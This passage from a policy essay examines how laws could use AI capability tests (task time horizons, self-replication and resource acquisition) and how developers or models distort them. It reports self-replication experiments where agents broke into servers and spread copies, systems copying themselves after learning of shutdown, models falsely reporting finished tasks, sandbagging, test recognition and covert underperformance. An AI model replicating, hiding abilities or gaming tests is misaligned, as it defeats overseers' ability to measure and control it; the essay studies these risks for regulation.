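| Upper bound of the interval | Duty applies | 4 hours |
| Point estimate | No duty | 10 hours |
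| Lower bound of the interval | No duty | 20 hours |

A rule based on the point estimate splits the risk of error between developers and the public. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the system's true horizon is above 10 hours and it escapes the duty by mistake. Other developers, with estimates just over the threshold, would bear duties that they should not. The rule is simple to apply, but it treats precise and very imprecise tests the same way.

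Using the lower bound makes the public bear the risk of uncertainty. The regulator must in effect prove that the system is over the threshold, and here the estimate would have to reach 20 hours before the duty applied. Opus 4.6, with a central estimate of 12 hours, would have been exempt because its lower bound was 5.3 hours. The rule also gives developers a reason to limit testers' time or access, since doing so tends to widen the interval and so postpone the duty.

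The upper-bound rule counts uncertainty against the developer, who then has a reason to pay for a better test. A small company would find it harder than Anthropic or OpenAI to afford the testing needed to narrow the interval. A saturated task set can also make the upper bound nearly meaningless. With a threshold of 60 hours, Opus 4.6 would have triggered the duty even though its central estimate was 12 hours. On the same trend, the duty starts nine months earlier under the upper-bound rule than under the lower-bound rule.

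One statute can use more than one of these rules. Heim and Koessler's principle is that cruder measures should carry lighter and more reversible duties. On that principle, a law could require developers to notify the regulator, secure the weights and test further when the upper bound crosses the threshold. It could ban release only when the lower bound also crosses it, or when there is evidence of a more specific danger. The developer of the 8-hour system would have to report it and pay for more testing but could still sell it.

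The law would also have to specify whose estimate counts. METR tests models by agreement with their developers. It had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also says its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR does not promise to cover every important model, and in the summer of 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon estimate. An official tester would need a legal right to access the model and to publish its findings.

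A law that uses this measure would also need a frozen version of the test, or at least a rule for changes to it. When METR moved to a larger task set in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new figures generally fell inside the old confidence intervals. That is reassuring for research, but the intervals are so wide that a model's new estimate could stay inside the old interval and still cross a legal threshold.

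### What the tasks leave out

The horizon covers a narrow range of work. METR acknowledges that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian mention METR's own attempt with video-understanding tasks, where the time people needed for a task was a poor predictor of AI success, and a separate study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

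This objection is weaker for a law than for a forecast about jobs. Software, machine learning and cybersecurity are close to the abilities that worry legislators, namely breaking into networks and building better AI. A horizon measured on tasks in these fields would be a reasonable basis for duties concerning those two dangers, but a poor one for judging whether an agent can earn money, deceive a bank or persuade people to help it.

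The scaffold and the token budget are a more serious problem for a legal test. METR tries to find a suitable scaffold for each model, either a general one or the developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex, and then checks whether the model ran short of tokens. This is sensible research practice, but it leaves a good deal to the tester's judgement. In the UK institute's cyber experiment, one model made a sixfold gain with a bigger token budget, which is larger than the entire interval in the ten-hour example. A threshold based on time horizon is therefore incomplete unless the statute also specifies a token budget.

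Critics also object that the tasks are too tidy. Each has clear instructions and an answer that a program can score, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning succeeds best on this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

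Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. Naam finds that, at 80% success, extrapolations of METR's measure are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the one in Google's. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But Naam compares the companies' data with horizons inferred from Epoch AI's general index of ability, not with ones METR measured, so some of the gap may come from the inference. Epoch AI's own staff had a similar result in a smaller test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

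METR itself describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real labour. It reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic score. It compares an agent with a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, not with an experienced colleague. METR's November update tested judgement directly. In one task, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

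How much the messiness of real tasks matters for a legal trigger depends on what lawmakers fear an agent will do. An attacker's agent gets clear feedback when it tries a stolen password or starts a copied model on a new computer, much as it does in METR's tests. But when an agent chooses a research direction, nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A horizon measured on tidy tasks is therefore likely to exaggerate an agent's ability to replace researchers more than its ability to break into computers.

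The scale itself also calls for caution, because equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. The standard model assumes a straight-line relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, and their model better predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting. They found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so progress from three minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Nobody knows whether the scale has another flat stretch among much longer tasks. If it has one between 10 and 40 hours, a slight improvement could carry a system across that whole range, and a law with duties at 10, 20 and 40 hours would impose them all at once.

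### How long agents work unattended

A time horizon of five hours refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not measure how much freedom anyone gives the agent. The best published evidence on that is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

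Anthropic measured the length of a turn, the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the moment Claude stops or the user interrupts. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compares a figure of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and adds that the median turn is much shorter. It cautions against a direct comparison because METR tests agents with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. Even without those differences, an agent working seven times as fast as a person would need only about 43 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

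Anthropic also found that as users gained experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted by the Greek Courier, reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

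These figures come from one company's product and predate the much stronger models of late 2026. They also cover only sessions in which a person was available to answer, so they would exclude an agent that runs overnight on a schedule with nobody watching, which is a clearer case of granted autonomy.

If the overhang is real, a law triggered by long unattended runs would take effect well after the ability existed, and people could quickly close the gap between ability and use. A horizon test would detect the ability earlier but would not identify which companies were using it. A regulator would need usage logs for that, and operators could manipulate even those. If a duty began after an hour of unattended work, an operator could avoid it by clicking "approve" every 50 minutes without reading anything.

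## Tests of self-replication and independent acquisition of resources

An agent with a long time horizon may still depend on its developer for the computer it runs on. Autonomous replication is a system's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help. A system that did this would no longer depend on its developer's computers, so the developer could not stop it by switching them off. Acquiring resources means getting money or computing power that nobody has given the system. Researchers have tested both abilities since 2023, and in 2026 several models broke into simplified target computers and set up working copies there. The tests differ widely in what the researchers supplied, so a statute would have to define these abilities more precisely than most of the tests do.

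### From the first tests to a red line

METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (March 2023) announced tests of GPT-4 and Claude by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. The team connected the models to software that let them take actions, and gave them goals such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. It judged that neither model could replicate on its own. The standard was demanding because a system had to earn money and use it to obtain more computing power, as well as copy itself.

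A year later, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of red lines. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists wanted governments to register models above "compute or capability thresholds", and said developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. They met senior Chinese officials the next day, who expressed enthusiasm, according to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

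Lawmakers have since taken up the idea in a recital of the EU AI Act and in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. But the Beijing wording would make a poor statute. It requires both approval and assistance, so a system that copied itself unaided on its owner's orders would violate it. It also concerns what a system is able to do, and any agent that is good at installing software can probably copy itself if given the files and a second computer.

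### RepliBench's four capabilities

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, is the most detailed attempt to break replication into parts. The institute reasoned backwards from a system spreading across the internet to four capabilities it would need: obtaining money or computing power, obtaining its own weights, installing itself on new computers, and persisting there by keeping its access and avoiding people who want to regain control.

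Each capability has several families of tasks, 20 in all. The institute counts 65 tasks in its text and 86 in a figure caption. One family of resource tasks requires the agent to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, and another requires it to pass the kind of identity check that banks use. The weights tasks require it to extract a model's weights from servers with varying levels of protection. In one replication family, the agent must start copies of itself across a network, and those copies must be able to do the same. One persistence family involves building a system to control a network of machines.

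The institute tested seven leading models. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. Air, Volkov and colleagues identify it as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). This measure of success is lenient because, if the attempts are independent, a system that succeeds on average only once in 15 tries has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

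Models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as a cloud provider's website or a cryptocurrency transaction. Some persuaded simulated people to give them money, but every model failed the identity check. They also struggled to get past realistic protection around the weights and to set up copies that kept running. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The early stages were still easier than the later ones.

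RepliBench scores the components of self-replication separately and does not test the complete process. The institute argues that a model that cannot do all the components probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all will succeed at replicating. A regulator could therefore use the benchmark to excuse weak models from further testing. Even this use assumes that the models attempted the tasks. Some reported finishing tasks they had not started, and others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue.

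### The Fudan studies

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems built on two publicly available models could copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. In one failed trial, the agent shut down its own model by mistake.

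The group's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 models and required the copy to run in a separate container, a kind of lightweight virtual machine. It reports that 11 of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded seven times. One of the 11 used a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

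The dispute is whether this counts as self-replication or ordinary software installation. The 2025 study defines self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with the same functions on a device the system already "has access to". The researchers supplied the model's files, the target and the login details. No system had to earn money, so none met ARC's standard. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete replica on other machines or clusters, so copying on one device would not meet its definition either.

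Pan and his co-authors reply that the task involves more than copying files, because the agent has to work out what is missing and get both the model and its scaffold running without a list of steps. Their test was also stricter in one respect than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had their systems install a small public model, Mistral-7B. The Fudan systems had to reproduce themselves, so each copy could in principle make another. The group suspects that the companies' low scores came from poor elicitation. Its studies are good evidence that fairly weak models could complete the installation stage by 2024. They provide little evidence about how a system would get a computer, pay for it or keep it.

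Critics also object that the systems were following an instruction. This matters much less for a legal trigger based on capability, because a criminal could give the same instruction. The AI Security Institute's trends report defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, but in its tests the Institute tells the model what to do. It had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts, whereas Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a system doing an unrelated task copied itself after learning of a planned shutdown. A law that counted only spontaneous copying would be very hard to apply, because testers could not prompt the behaviour and would have to wait for it to occur.

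### Results from 2026

Newer tests require the agent to break into its target. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade had agents attack a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, as did Qwen3.6-27B, a model with published weights that needs only one data-centre chip.

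These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its 12 successes were 15% of the total. Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of ability, but legislators would have to write the exclusion into the law, because including refusals cuts GPT-5.4's success rate by more than half.

The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models installed a copy of a Qwen model because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. In the longest run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. No person intervened after the first prompt, and the researchers ended the run while the last copy could still continue.

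In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied models small enough to run on household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model with published weights, completed the whole sequence on a simulated network. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With only five trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 38% to 96%. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Such a replicator would spread slowly, doubling every few days, but no one could switch it off from a central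 point.

| Test | Where the copy ran | What the researchers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, first study | Same computer | Computer and model files | 5 and 9 successes in 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, second study | Separate container | Login details and model files | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
| Air and colleagues | Server the agent broke into | Model files and an easy target | 0% to 81% of runs, depending on the model |
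| Zhou and Freeman | Simulated network of eight devices | Network without passwords | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in 4 of 5 trials |

None of these systems had to earn the money for its computing power, so no system has met ARC's 2023 standard in the published tests. However, a system that can take over other people's computers may not need money.

Leading developers gave self-replication less weight in their own policies as the scores rose. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards in its safety framework, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but none on replication.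 A legal trigger based on replication would therefore add a duty that these companies no longer impose on themselves.

### How the stages combine

Suppose that replication has four stages and that a system completes each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing a whole run is

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

With five independent attempts, its chance of at least one complete run is

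1 − (1 − 0.41)^5 ≈ 0.93

An AI system that must complete four stages to replicate, and succeeds at each 80% of the time, has a 41% chance of replicating in one attempt and a 65% chance of doing so at least once in two. A law that applied to systems with a better than even chance of replicating would exempt this system if the test allowed one attempt and cover it if the test allowed two. If the tester supplies the weights and logs the agent into the target, two stages remain and a single attempt succeeds 64% of the time. If a person completes one of the four stages, a single attempt succeeds 51% of the time. If the agent can retry each failed stage once, its success rate rises to 96% per stage and 85% for the whole run. A legal definition must therefore state the number of attempts, the starting access and the human help allowed.

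The assumption that repeated attempts succeed or fail independently is also doubtful, since repeated runs at the same task mostly had the same outcome in METR's time-horizon tests. An escaped system could choose among many targets, so a test should include a variety of them.

Scores for individual stages can rank systems in the wrong order. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained full control of the server in 81% of runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in 58% of runs and produced a working copy in 33%. A regulator that measured only the break-in would have wrongly rated Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the better replicator, so the deciding test needs complete runs.

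Copies must also be able to make further copies. When copies of the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked new targets, they succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. For the number of copies to grow, each must produce more than one successor on average before someone removes it. Each copy would need about 12 attempts to do this at a 9% success rate, and two at 81%. Even with a low success rate, copies could therefore multiply where vulnerable machines are plentiful.

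### Elements of a statutory definition

A legislature could define a system as capable of autonomous replication if, without human help, it sets up a working copy of itself, or of a system with similar abilities, on computers and with resources that nobody provided, and the copy or its successors keep running for a stated time. The definition would also specify the starting point and the number of attempts allowed. Each part of this definition would be hard to apply in some cases.

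The definition of self-replication should require a copy that does not depend on the original or its developer. An agent that starts a second agent connected to the same company's model has not escaped, because the company can cut off both. The copy need not be identical. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows that small language models can reproduce by altering their own weights or by training a new model on samples of their output, though training a large successor this way is still too expensive. The Beijing statement's phrase about systems of similar or greater ability would cover models produced in either way.

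In deciding whether an agent acted unaided, an instruction to replicate should not count as help, but a tester's correction of an error during the run should. ARC at first let people make small corrections and later stopped. An agent that hires a freelancer to pass an identity check is a harder case. If the freelancer's work counted as human help, an agent would escape the definition because it was good at recruiting people. It would be better to exclude only help from the tester or the developer, and to treat any help the agent arranges for itself as part of its own ability.

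A company might give an agent a cloud account and a monthly budget and tell it to rent servers when demand rises. If the agent then starts three more copies of itself, this is self-replication under the Fudan definition, although the company has merely granted the agent some autonomy. The law should treat a server as provided to the agent if the owner authorised the agent to rent it, and as not provided if the agent exceeds its budget or keeps a copy running after an order to stop. Authorised copying does not show whether the agent could replicate without the account, so the tester has to remove the account to find out.

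The definition should count only resources that the agent was not given. If a tester gives an agent $100 and it rents a server for a week, it has shown only that it can spend money, so any starting sum should be too small to pay for the required period. The definition should also count computing power taken by intrusion, because a worm that spread through insecure television boxes would never meet a definition that required earned money.

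If a test requires self-replication to be sustained for a stated time, that period should apply to the whole line of copies, because a system whose copies each survive for two days could still persist for months if each copy reproduces before it stops running. The Palisade chain would meet a two-hour requirement, but nobody knows whether it would meet a 30-day one.

If a legal test of self-replication required a model to extract its own secret weights, a developer with excellent security would pass and escape any duty to maintain that security. Where the duty is to protect the weights, the tester should give the model its weights and test the remaining stages of replication.

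### Simulated tests and real networks

Sceptics argue that artificial tests are weak evidence of what would happen in the outside world. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, which were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. The same complaint applies to the Palisade tests, where each target had one easy flaw and no defences. In its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the AI Security Institute considered the models it had tested unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions.

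The objection is strongest against the claim that a successful system could spread across the internet today. It is weaker against a legal test, which only has to show that a system has an ability worth guarding against. Parts of the newer experiments also used real hardware. Palisade's intercontinental chain ran on ordinary rented machines, and Anthropic got a 26-billion-parameter model working, slowly, across 15 cheap television boxes.

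Results from stronger models have weakened the objection that the test targets are too easy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a company network built without a deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it with their cyber safeguards disabled. The test did not cover copying a model, but it shows that models no longer need a deliberately weakened target to break in.

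Persistence remains the least certain stage because simulations cannot reproduce how cloud companies, police and security firms would respond to a spreading AI, and no responsible tester would release one to find out. A law that demanded real-world proof could therefore take effect only after an escape. Success in a realistic simulation would justify requirements to secure the weights, monitor agents and prepare a way to shut down copies. A ban on releasing the model would need stronger evidence, above all that copies can survive a defender's attempts to remove them.

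## How developers and models can distort a capability test

Tests of task length and self-replication measure ability accurately only if the system is trying and its developer wants it to do well. Developers usually want high scores on commercial benchmarks because they attract customers. A legal trigger reverses that incentive. If a time horizon above 10 hours brings audits and a delayed release, a developer whose system scores 11 hours would save money if it scored 9. The market limits this a little, since a company can't easily sell an agent that works for a week while reporting a 9-hour horizon to the regulator. But nobody advertises a model's skill at copying itself, so a regulator would have no sales claims to compare with a self-replication score.

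### Weak elicitation

The simplest way for a developer to get a low score is to give the model a poor scaffold, few tools or little time. The developer can still report the result truthfully. Researchers call the difference between a model's test score and the best performance anyone could get from it the elicitation gap.

The gap can be large. A bigger token budget alone brought a sixfold gain in the UK institute's cyber experiment. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues, estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from better prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. On those figures, if a developer left a low-cost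 improvement out of the test, adding it later could make a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

It is very hard to prove that a company held back on a capability test on purpose. A small company may lack the staff to build a good scaffold, and a large one may be short of time before a release. Both would report the same low score as a company that held back deliberately.

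### Removing or hiding a skill

A developer can also change the model or product so that the tested skill no longer appears. Legislators would sometimes want this, because a model that really has lost the ability to attack networks is safer, and its developer should be free of the duty. But it is hard to tell whether a skill has been removed or only hidden. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that shallow "unlearning", training meant to delete dangerous knowledge, can hide a skill without removing it. A malicious developer could also train a model to underperform only under test conditions.

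Safeguards can also distort a capability test, even when no one is dishonest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. When Fable's filters block a request about hacking, the product sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester using the public product would therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 on some of the hardest cyber tasks.

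Fable's users at least receive a notice when this happens. Anthropic first planned to weaken Fable's answers on advanced AI research without telling users but dropped the plan after complaints, according to Dean Ball's *Leviathan Waking* in Hyperdimensional. The company intended the plan as a safeguard, but an outside tester measuring how much Fable could speed up AI research would have got too low a score and had no way to tell. A law could avoid this problem by requiring tests of the model with its safeguards switched off and a separate test of the safeguards.

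### Models that recognise a test

A model might lower its own score without help from its developer. It would need to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and do so convincingly. The evidence is strongest for the first condition, recognising the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the AI. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each American company's model family, the newest model scored highest. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to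 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had started from near zero and came close to American ones within a few months.

These scores show what models can recognise when asked, but not whether a model working on a task considers that it might be in a test, or acts on that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on the recognition are separate abilities. Fable 5.2, a newer model, may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.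 peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns cheating on one task, not whether models hide their abilities.

Researchers have also produced underperformance by giving models a reason to score poorly. In one common design, a model answers questions about dangerous subjects after learning that a high score may lead its developer to remove that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models scored lower than usual in some such experiments. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to protect a long-term goal, and that goals in its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was. In an experiment described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers told models to hit a chosen accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Models that were better at following instructions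 and reasoning were also better at missing questions on request, so this skill will probably grow along with the abilities a law would measure.

Later results are more encouraging but harder to interpret. In Apollo's tests of an early version of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI included in its system card, the model scored 99.6% on a task where it had an incentive to score below 50%. But it voiced at least moderate suspicion of a test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the samples without the incentive. It may have answered honestly because it recognized the test. According to Forkast, Apollo later found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may write down its suspicions less often. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) makes the second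 explanation more plausible, because it finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

There is no good evidence that a released model has spontaneously hidden a dangerous ability from a regulator or an outside tester. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the nearest case, findings that OpenAI's model quietly did worse on real AI safety research. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates such behaviour from sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests, where a model would be trying to avoid restrictions on its use. The distinction matters less for a trigger based on AI research ability, because the test would consist of the same kind of work.

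### An attempt to catch sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested detection of deliberate underperformance with a game between two teams of three or four people. One team trained five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for the other to investigate. Two versions underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were not trained to underperform but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

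The investigating team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly judging all three honest models to be sandbagging and missing one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance.

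Training was much better at restoring the lost performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The same training also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

If fine-tuning restores an ability, that may be enough to trigger a legal duty. The trigger should depend on what the model can do, and a thief who stole the weights could fine-tune them too, so it is reasonable to count the higher score even if the model was not hiding the ability. The regulator needs proof of concealment only if it wants to punish someone.

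The result may be too optimistic for future models. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. Their tests also had clear right answers, unlike a week-long research project.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Car makers have shown how a regulated company can build a product to recognise its test. The US Environmental Protection Agency limited nitrogen oxides from diesel cars to 0.07 grams a mile and checked compliance in a laboratory. A car ran on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust.

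From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could identify this procedure. It monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves, and the speeds follow the published sequence. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. Otherwise it reduced them, and the agency later said the cars' emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit.

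Testing cars on the road instead of in the laboratory exposed the software. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. California's regulator investigated, and Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a recall that didn't solve the problem. In August 2015 an employee defied instructions from superiors and told the regulator that the cars behaved differently on rollers. The company formally admitted it in September, after the agencies refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

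When Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, American law already banned "defeat devices", parts that make emission controls less effective in normal driving, and required manufacturers to disclose any software that adjusted the controls. Regulators could therefore punish the concealment as well as the excess pollution. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. An AI law could likewise ban any feature that makes a model perform worse when it detects a test, and require developers to disclose every filter or instruction that changes performance on tested skills.

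The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker for detection. A car pollutes on every trip, so a few drives revealed that emissions were higher on the road than in the test. A model that can copy itself may never do so in ordinary work, in which case observing its normal use would not reveal the ability. Volkswagen's engineers also knew they had written software to cheat the test, whereas a model could learn during training to underperform on tests without anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

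### The June 2026 action against Claude Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, it received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

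The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the most likely basis is a 2018 export-control law, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. It also calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. A US official confirmed that the department had issued the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

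A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, called the flaws minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later acknowledged that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

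The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to AEI, a think tank.

Several commentators argued that the episode would teach companies to hide what their models can do. Rational Standard's *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* described Fable as the most carefully governed frontier model ever released, and said that withdrawing it signalled to the industry "that transparency is a liability". The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued more generally that rules which appear arbitrary encourage gaming and selective compliance. It noted that the same technique worked on OpenAI's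 GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. A company that fears such an order also has a reason to test less, because it can't be made to disclose results it never obtained.

The facts only partly support this argument. The order followed a failure of safeguards that another company reported, so a lower score on Anthropic's own capability tests might not have prevented it. The episode most directly discourages companies from inviting outsiders to attack a model's safeguards and from passing on what those outsiders find. Anthropic also offered more cooperation afterwards. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and quick notice of serious failures in its safeguards. But it made these promises under heavy pressure, and they are weak evidence of what a company would do if nobody had yet found a problem.

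Anthropic did not object in principle to government power over releases. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties two days before the June order. Published criteria and a right of appeal would answer most of the complaints about the order, but they would not remove the reward for a low score. They might increase it, because a company would know exactly which score to stay below.

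### Countermeasures and their limits

Fine-tuning before the test has the best experimental support. A law could require developers to train the model briefly on correct examples of each type of task and count the higher score. The investigators in the sandbagging game could use up to 16 examples written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but no stronger model exists to write them for the strongest model in the world. Examples from other tasks didn't work, so a tester would need new ones for each ability.

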